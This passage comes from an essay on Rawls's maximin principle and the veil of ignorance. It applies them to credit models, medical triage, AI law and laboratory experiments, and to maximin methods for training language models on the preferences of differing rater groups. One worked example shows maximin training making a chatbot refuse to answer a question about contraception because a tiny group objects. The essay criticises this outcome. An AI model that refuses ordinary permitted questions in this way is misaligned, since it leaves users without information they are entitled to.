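The first reply seems too strong, because Gustafsson never adds Alice's gains to Bob's and relies only on the fact that each of them can individually expect more. The second is more persuasive. If Alice loses the toss, she has 1 when the society could give her 3, and her earlier chance of getting 9 may not justify leaving her there. But this argument concerns what people owe one another after the toss. It does not show that self-interested people would choose the difference principle beforehand, which is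 what Rawls set out to prove.

In *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Chung (2021) gives another reply, that the cases are a few contrived examples with counterintuitive results. Rawls's parties compare whole conceptions of justice from a list, so one bad result need not rule out a conception if every rival has worse ones.

The dispute has since moved to models of whole economies. Chung (2022) used one to compare a utilitarian society with a Rawlsian society. Shibata and Wiens (2025), in *Utilitarianism does not dominate*, reject his claim that, under some conditions, the utilitarian society is better for some people and worse for none. Such a result would be surprising because, if both societies had the same options, leximin would already favor any arrangement that helped some people and harmed nobody, unless liberty or fair opportunity ruled it out.

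### Loans, triage and national law

Franke asked in 2021 how many decisions about algorithms resemble the original position. He concluded that most have no more than one of Rawls's three features. The table shows how these features apply to three examples.

| Decision | No reliable probabilities | Little to gain above the minimum | Grave possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | No | No | Sometimes |
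| Medical triage tool | Usually not | No | Yes |
| National AI law | Largely | Doubtful | Yes |

A lender has records of past loans, so it can estimate how often its model will be wrong. Applicants care about much more than a guaranteed minimum, since a loan may pay for a home or a business. A refusal is usually bearable if other lenders exist, but a debt that an applicant cannot repay may ruin them. The lender can also replace the model next year, whereas Rawls's parties choose once and for all.

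Triage has much higher stakes, which is a good reason for caution. But hospitals usually know something about survival rates, and the second condition clearly fails, because every additional patient who recovers matters. A hospital could reasonably give extra weight to the sickest patients without giving them absolute priority.

The case for maximin is strongest for a national law or an international convention on AI. Legislators cannot attach reliable probabilities to the effects of technology that does not exist yet, and some of those effects could be disastrous and hard to reverse. Even here, Franke doubts the second condition because the potential benefits of AI are so large. A law designed only to guard against the worst outcome might prevent medical advances that people behind the veil would want.

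He also describes systems for which caution is a fault. If someone has visited ten museums of impressionist painting, a very cautious recommendation program would suggest an eleventh, but it would be more useful if it sometimes suggested something they might dislike, since they can always leave. For a robot vacuum cleaner that has to recognize dust, the sensible aim is good average performance over thousands of small decisions.

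### Why error rates require probabilities

Franke also objects that the veil hides the facts people need to choose between models. Suppose two credit models make the following mistakes in every 100 applications.

| | Wrongful refusals | Loans that borrowers cannot repay |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 2 |
| Second model | 10 | 6 |

Someone who knows only which outcomes are possible cannot tell these models apart, because both sometimes refuse good applicants and both sometimes make bad loans. If a bad loan is worse for the applicant than a wrongful refusal, both models have the same worst outcome. Under maximin, a third model that refuses everyone would be better than either, because its worst outcome is a wrongful refusal, but nobody would design a credit system this way.

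On Gustafsson's reading of Rawls, the veil rules out guesses about who one is but allows knowledge of risks that have an objective basis, such as a measured error rate. People could then know that a model wrongly refuses 20% of one group and 10% of another without knowing which group they belong to. Minimax group fairness assumes this thin veil. Because people behind it know the probabilities within each group, the first of Rawls's three conditions no longer fully supports maximin.

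### The veil of uncertainty

For detailed decisions, Franke prefers the veil of uncertainty proposed by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Behind this veil, people know how likely the various outcomes are, but not which role they will have in a long series of later decisions. They expect to win some of these decisions and lose others, so out of self-interest they choose the rules that will serve them best over the whole series.

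Suppose a wrongful refusal does an applicant one unit of harm and a bad loan does three. The first credit model then causes 20 + 3 × 2 = 26 units of harm per 100 applications, and the second causes 10 + 3 × 6 = 28, so someone who expects to apply many times would choose the first. If a bad loan did only two units of harm, the totals would be 24 and 22, and the second model would be better. The choice depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does, and researchers can try to measure both.

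Franke sees several defensible ways to combine the two veils. Designers could use the original position for broad principles and laws but not for individual models. They could use Rawls's veil for laws and the veil of uncertainty for models, or use the veil of uncertainty for both. The second option resembles Rawls's account of how a society applies its principles, in which people learn more facts as they move from the original position to a constitution, then legislation, and finally particular cases.

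Lawyers already adjust the veil in this way. The Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) applies the veil to the choice of a rule for paying lawyers. People know they will be in a lawsuit but not which side they will be on, and a further version hides their wealth as well. The choice of what to hide can determine the result. If the designers of a credit model hide only which applicant each person is, everyone behind the veil will want generous lending. If the designers also hide whether each person is an applicant or a saver whose deposits fund the loans, people behind the veil will also worry about defaults.

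The veil of uncertainty has its own weakness, because it assumes that luck will even out over a series of decisions. When ten lenders refuse someone because they all use the same model, the ten refusals are effectively one decision. That person's luck does not even out across them, so Rawls's reasons for caution regain some of their force.

### What groups chose in the laboratory

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) experimentally tested two predictions that they drew from Rawls, that people behind a veil of ignorance would reach unanimous agreement and that they would agree on the difference principle. Participants discussed how a hypothetical society should distribute income, without knowing which income class they would belong to, and tried to settle on one principle, which would affect their own pay.

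The experimenters offered four main principles. The following figures are invented, but they show how the principles differ.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 | Highest average |
| 2 | $14,000 | $45,000 | $33,000 | Highest average with a floor of $12,000 |
| 3 | $18,000 | $32,000 | $24,000 | Highest minimum (the difference principle) |
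| 4 | $16,000 | $28,000 | $22,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $12,000 |

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) brings together experiments from North America and a replication in Poland. More than three-quarters of the groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose the difference principle. The groups cared about the poorest people, but limited how much average income they would give up to help them. In the table, they would give up $3,000 of average income to lift the lowest income above $12,000, but not another $9,000 to raise it from $14,000 to $18,000.

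Other experiments have had participants decide individually, by majority vote or through one randomly chosen member. The difference principle generally received little support in these experiments when it was applied to final incomes. In a later American experiment, 470 people in groups of five considered similar principles. The floor principle had an average rank of about 1.6, where 1 was best and 4 was worst, and 58% of participants had preferred the principle that their group eventually chose. Group pressure therefore doesn't fully explain the floor's popularity, although many people ended up with a principle they had not preferred.

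These results are less damaging to Rawls than they look. The principle the groups favored resembles average utility with a guaranteed minimum, the rival against which he thought the argument for maximin was weakest. The results do undermine the simpler claim that anyone who reasons behind a veil of ignorance will choose maximin.

The closest equivalent to the income floor in machine learning is the minimum standard for every group that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed. A parity metric is more like the limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, which few groups chose. If people felt about error rates as they do about incomes, those behind the veil would favor a minimum standard over both parity and minimax training. But error rates have no obvious equivalent of a poverty line, so people might find it harder to agree on where to set the minimum.

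### Experiments with other choices

People seem to move toward the utilitarian answer behind a different veil. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on moral dilemmas, including whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Participants were more likely to approve of the push if they first considered what they would want given an equal chance of being any of the six people.

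Harsanyi assumed equal chances and Rawls did not, so the researchers' question already included a step toward utilitarianism. The dilemma also doesn't distinguish the two theories very well. Someone dies under either option, so maximin ranks the options equally, and leximin favors saving five people over saving one. A person could therefore approve of the push under either theory.

Experiments about an AI assistant had a more Rawlsian result. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. They played a game in which group members harvested trees from better or worse positions, and chose whether an assistant should prioritize the worst-placed members or maximize the group's total harvest. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-placed more often than those who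 did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have helped them.

Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this preference, and people behind the veil more often mentioned fairness as their reason. Caution and concern for equality are hard to separate, since *Biases in choices about fairness* reports that people who dislike risk more also tend to dislike inequality more. The distinction matters because a choice made only out of caution would support insurance more than justice. However, participants chose between two principles, neither of which guaranteed a floor. The result shows that the veil can increase support for the worst-off, but not that people would give them absolute priority.

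The veil of ignorance does not always lead people to agree. In a laboratory experiment, Michael Kurschilgen asked some participants to state their moral views behind the veil before they made choices. According to UniDistance, a Swiss university, this made their choices less selfish but widened the divide between supporters of equality and supporters of efficiency. The wish to conform did not reduce the divide. Removing self-interest may therefore expose a moral disagreement that it had partly hidden.

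Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the income experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents also favored the highest income with a floor, and agreed on it considerably more often than human groups did. Their judgments changed with the underlying language model and with the language in which the researchers described each agent's persona. This is weak evidence about justice, since language models learn from human writing and may repeat a popular answer. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who would let AI agents divide resources, because switching models could change the principle the agents follow.

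In surveys about fairness metrics, respondents judge a model from outside rather than from behind a veil of ignorance, so they do not have to imagine being one of the people it affects. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) found that statistical parity came closest to people's judgments about models that predict crime and skin cancer. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena and colleagues, 2019) examined how people think a loan officer should divide money between two applicants with different repayment rates. Respondents tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate. Neither survey tested maximin, and the public may have no settled view for engineers to follow, since the first result favors equality between groups and the second favors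 individual merit.

### What such choices can prove

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think experiments can succeed where philosophers have failed. Rawls and Harsanyi started from similar situations and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests to them that no one person can foresee what people with different values and experiences would agree on after a real discussion. In *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue more cautiously that if most people behind a veil favor a judgment, this is evidence for it, provided the veil is effective (participants actually set aside their own interests) and robust (small changes to the experiment do not change the result).

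Both requirements are hard to meet. A student told to ignore her social class still has the beliefs she formed while growing up in it. The footbridge and the harvest game also produced opposite results, which suggests that people respond strongly to how an experimenter sets up the choice.

Rawls's theory is also hard to test in a laboratory because the stakes are too low. He derives his principles from what rational people would choose when their liberty and whole future are at stake and they can never reconsider. Laboratory participants risk only a few dollars, so two of his conditions for maximin, grave losses and little interest in further gains, do not hold. If they reject maximin, they are doing what Rawls would advise. The experiments may be more relevant to engineers than to Rawls, since choosing between two recommendation programs or two credit models is often much more like a laboratory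 choice than a choice in the original position.

Even if everyone behind a veil of ignorance voted for the same principle, that would not show the principle is just, because they could all have made the same mistake about probability. Deck and colleagues warn against inferring how AI systems ought to behave from how people behave, and the same caution applies to these votes.

Experiments may be better suited to testing another part of Rawls's argument, which he calls the strains of commitment. He holds that people should agree only to principles they could willingly live by wherever they ended up, including at the bottom, and whether people can do this is partly a question of psychology. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested a version of this by having participants work and pay redistributive taxes under a principle, then asking whether they still accepted it. Researchers could do the same with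 a lending or hiring model by asking applicants it had wrongly rejected whether they still accepted the principle behind it.

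## Maximin in the training of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write answers for users who disagree about what a good answer is. This differs from lending and hiring, where a model sorts people and its mistakes affect them. Since 2024, several teams have applied maximin to users' disagreement by training language models to satisfy the least satisfied group as well as possible.

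### How one reward can overlook a minority

Developers commonly train language models with a three-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train the model on examples of good answers. Next, they show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the version from the first step.

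The scores usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

A lead of one point therefore means about a 73% chance.

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer short ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 90% of the time. The detailed answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of all comparisons. A single reward model scores the detailed answer about one point higher, so the language model learns to write detailed answers for everyone, even though a fifth of the raters would score the short answer more than two points higher. The raters may also differ from the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if they are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model reflects an accidental way of combining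 their preferences rather than the preferences of society.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result about single rewards. They compare the language model trained on pooled ratings with one trained for a particular group alone. For that group, the pooled model falls short by at least

c × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on the model and the training settings. If the group's share drops from 50% to 10%, the last factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9. However, any model that gives everyone the same answers must disappoint somebody if groups want incompatible things. Maximin can change who bears the shortfall but cannot remove it.

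In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, the latter worse than chance.

### A reward for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues first train several reward models. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In their tests it had sorted every user correctly after four rounds, without anyone labeling the groups. They then look for the language model π that achieves

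max over π of minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here rᵤ(x, y) is group u's reward for answer y to prompt x, and KL measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced reviews that were positive but long, while training with maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case, because neither group had a preference about the quality the other wanted.

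A larger test used three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Group | One reward, raters 10:1 | One reward, raters 1:1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, majority | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| First pair, minority | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second pair, majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
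| Second pair, minority | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third pair, majority | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Third pair, minority | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Compared with the single reward at ten to one, maximin raised the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points and helped the majority slightly. But the maximin models seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the minority gained two to eight points, and the average gain for the two groups was about one to five. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from balancing the raters, just as much of it came from equal sampling in the hospital data.

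Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that maximin also depends on the balance between groups. When they repeated the film review test with smaller minorities, maximin served the two groups about equally well only when the minority was at least about 20%. Below that, the algorithm had too few ratings to learn what the minority wanted. Their remedy assumes that groups share some tastes. Everyone's ratings help to identify a common set of features, and each group's own ratings determine only how much weight the group gives to each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20% over the original method, with the clearest benefit for small minorities.

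### Protecting the group with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without a reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. The loss on one comparison is

−ln σ(βh)

where h measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred answer, and σ converts βh into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if training has changed nothing (βh = 0), 0.31 if βh = 1 and 1.31 if βh = −1. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the highest average loss of any group, using much the same game of shifting weights as minimax training of classifiers.

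Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the highest group loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. They say that it offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They also warn that maximin may be too conservative, and suggest a version that gives up some protection for the worst-served group to improve the average.

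Both methods apply maximin, but they protect groups from different things. A low reward means that a group dislikes the answers it gets, while a high loss means that the model predicts the group's choices badly. A group with inconsistent tastes could have a high loss and still like the answers it gets. Ramesh and colleagues also include the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer differently for Nigeria and Japan. Within each country, though, they treat the most popular survey option as the preferred one, so the method does not help a Nigerian who holds a minority view there.

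### When one group decides for everyone

Suppose a chatbot must handle a question about contraception the same way for all users. Group A makes up four-fifths of users and group B nearly all the rest. Group C, which is too small to affect the average much, thinks a chatbot should not discuss the subject at all.

| Response | Reward, A | Reward, B | Average of A and B | Reward, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
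| Detailed answer | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 1 |
| Short answer | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Summary, then details | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 1 |
| Refusal | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 9 |

Training on the average reward selects the detailed answer, which suits group A but gives group B a reward of 2. If only A and B count, maximin selects the summary followed by details, because its lowest reward is 6. This seems a good compromise, since A loses two points and B gains four.

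When group C is included, the lowest reward is 1 for every real answer and 2 for a refusal. Maximin therefore selects the refusal, which gives A five points less and B three points less than the compromise. The result would be the same even if C were one user in a thousand. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) similarly notes that one person with a welfare of 0 makes the minimum 0, whatever everyone else's welfare is.

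The result also depends on where each group's scale begins, which developers cannot infer from comparisons. Adding five points to all of C's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. But C's rewards would then be 6, 6, 6 and 14, and maximin would again select the compromise. Developers have to set the scales by some convention, which can determine who counts as worst-off. In the setting that Mukherjee and colleagues analyze, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences distinguish least sharply between answers, so maximin would give priority to the people who care least about which answer they get.

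Measuring each group's shortfall from its own favorite response removes the problem of where the scale begins, but C can still decide the outcome. Any real answer leaves C eight points short, while a refusal leaves A seven points short and B five. A rule that minimizes the largest shortfall therefore also selects the refusal.

Raters' choices also may not show how strongly they feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) considers data with only one comparison from each rater. If two answers each win half the time, the raters may all be indifferent, or half may love the first answer and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. A supporter of maximin would want to treat these two populations differently, but their data look the same. To tell them apart, developers would need several choices from each rater, or ratings of how much each answer matters to that rater.

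### Giving groups different answers

If the chatbot knew which group each user belonged to, it could give A the detailed answer, B the short one and C a refusal. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method of this kind for chatbots that have information about their users, such as saved settings. Groups may overlap, so a user might count as both a nurse and a Spanish speaker. The goal is for every group to do nearly as well as it would under the single policy best for it, rather than to raise the lowest group.

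Their measure, distortion, divides a group's welfare under that policy by its welfare under the trained model. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group could have had 28% more. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a standard method that treats everyone alike. With enough data, and if raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, no group's distortion should exceed

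(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β reflects how consistently raters choose what they like better. This limit is about 1.3 when β is 2 and about 5 when β is 10. More consistent raters make the guarantee weaker because someone with a mild preference then chooses almost as predictably as someone with a strong one, which hides how much each choice matters. The limit covers the worst possible case, and a group whose members share a favorite answer can expect a distortion close to 1.

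Other recent methods change different parts of the process. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. It shows that maximizing average utility can leave a subgroup's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's, and that giving some people more weight can fix this. *DARC* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and accounts for disagreement when the model chooses an answer. *TPO* (2026) adds protection against changes in preferences and prompts after training.

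Giving different groups different answers would resolve much of the conflict over coffee or writing style. It would not satisfy group C if its members object to what other people read, nor would it help someone defamed in a chatbot's answer to another user. The company also needs to know who belongs to which group. For political or religious groups, learning this could require the kind of monitoring that Rawls's first principle restricts.

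### Dissatisfied raters and disadvantaged people

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from an egalitarian rule in the work of Amartya Sen and do not present it as Rawls's. Others, such as Rosenfeld and Xu, associate Rawls with maximizing the lowest individual utility. But as Manski notes, Rawls applied his maximin argument only to primary goods. Liking a chatbot's answers is not a primary good. Someone who is hard to please might be unhappy with every answer and still have a high income, secure rights and good prospects.

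The survey experiment illustrates the difference. The worst-served groups were the second and fifth, which would be Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries. Japan is much richer than Nigeria or India and supplied the most data. If this reading is right, maximin training gave extra weight to a rich country because the model predicted its survey answers badly. This may be a sensible way to improve a model, but it has little to do with helping the least advantaged.

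In experiments by Weidinger and colleagues, people behind a veil of ignorance tended to favor helping the worst-placed, and everyone could see who had the fewest trees. For language models, somebody has to decide who counts as worst-off, which the experiments do not settle. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to align a model with diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. A developer following Rawls would probably start with poor users and measure something that affects their prospects, such as whether the model gives correct advice about welfare benefits in their language.

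### Languages, dialects and promises about later

Some critics in language technology think Rawls's principle is the wrong standard for such gaps because it leaves loopholes. Companies often build products for young, urban speakers of English first, and justify this by saying faster progress will eventually benefit everyone. The critics reply that the benefits often never reach other languages. Their example is Danish speech recognition in the early 2020s. A multinational company had trained the best publicly available program on recordings of people aged 20 to 30 from Denmark's largest cities, and it worked well for young city dwellers but terribly for other Danes.

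A second loophole is to test a product on a representative sample of its current users, which leaves out anyone who stopped using it because it served them badly. The critics therefore want roughly equal performance for all groups. They argue that a group's position relative to others matters more than its absolute position, because a group that falls behind is likely to leave. They add that large gaps can indicate that a model relies on accidental patterns, and that early praise from well-served users leaves everyone else disappointed.

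The difference principle requires more than some gain for the worst-off, so the first loophole is narrower than it looks. Suppose a speech program gets 10% of words wrong in English and 30% in Danish, and its maker can afford only one of two projects.

| | Error, English | Error, Danish |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 30% |
| English project | 4% | 28% |
| Danish project | 9% | 18% |

Both projects help both groups, but maximin selects the Danish one because it does the most for the worse-served group. A parity metric would select it too. A company that chose the English project and promised to help Danish speakers later would violate the difference principle unless the delay eventually left them better off. The critics have mainly found a problem of proof, since outsiders can rarely check what else a company could have done or whether it will keep its promise.

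The second loophole is more serious for maximin in machine learning, which can protect only groups that appear in the data. It can help to keep a group from leaving, as Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete test suggests, but it cannot help speakers of a language that the product does not support. Strict equality, however, can require levelling down. If no affordable project could bring Danish errors below 18%, a rule of equal performance would require the company to withhold any English version with fewer errors.

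### What users and others can claim

Critics also complain that scholars borrow Rawls's ideas without essential parts of his theory. Maximin training is a clear example, since it keeps the concern for the lowest position but leaves out primary goods, social institutions and the priority of liberty. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) keeps more of the theory, turning Rawls's principles, in his order of priority, into guidelines for organizations and policy-makers. It covers every organization that provides or uses AI because these systems profoundly affect people's lives.

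Westerstrand's first guideline is that an AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. This rules out mass surveillance and manipulation that reduces people's autonomy, even when these practices would benefit the least advantaged. A chatbot that inferred its users' religion to please the least satisfied group might therefore fail this guideline whatever its minimum reward. Westerstrand also points out that a global chatbot operates under many governments, some of them undemocratic, whereas Rawls wrote mainly about the institutions of a single society.

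Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, move further from maximin. They reject the idea that developers should simply align AI with users' intentions, or make it helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, those aims give too little guidance when several parties have a stake in what a system does, and don't address the need to justify its behavior to everyone it affects. They argue that in a society where people disagree about values, AI should follow principles produced by a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes such a process as social deliberation that leads to principles people actively endorse, and expresses hope that more participatory methods will make this possible.

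This view could handle group C better than a reward score does. Under maximin, C's wish that nobody should read about contraception results in a low score that the model must raise. In a fair discussion, people could ask whether C has any claim over what others read, and whether that claim is as strong as a user's need for medical information. They might well agree that C's members are entitled to avoid the subject themselves but not to prevent others from asking about it. The same discussion could give considerable weight to a small group that a model insults or puts in danger. However, the proposal does not identify the right principles in advance, and a company could call almost any consultation fair.

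*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends putting less effort into involving people in training and more into making AI accountable to the people it affects. It compares AI with unelected decision-makers such as public health officials and car designers. People usually have good reason to accept the decisions of these experts, who are overseen indirectly by democratic institutions and can give reasons that others can challenge. Similar accountability for a chatbot might let a Danish pensioner whom the speech program keeps misunderstanding demand to know how well it works for people of her age and region, and take the answer to a regulator.
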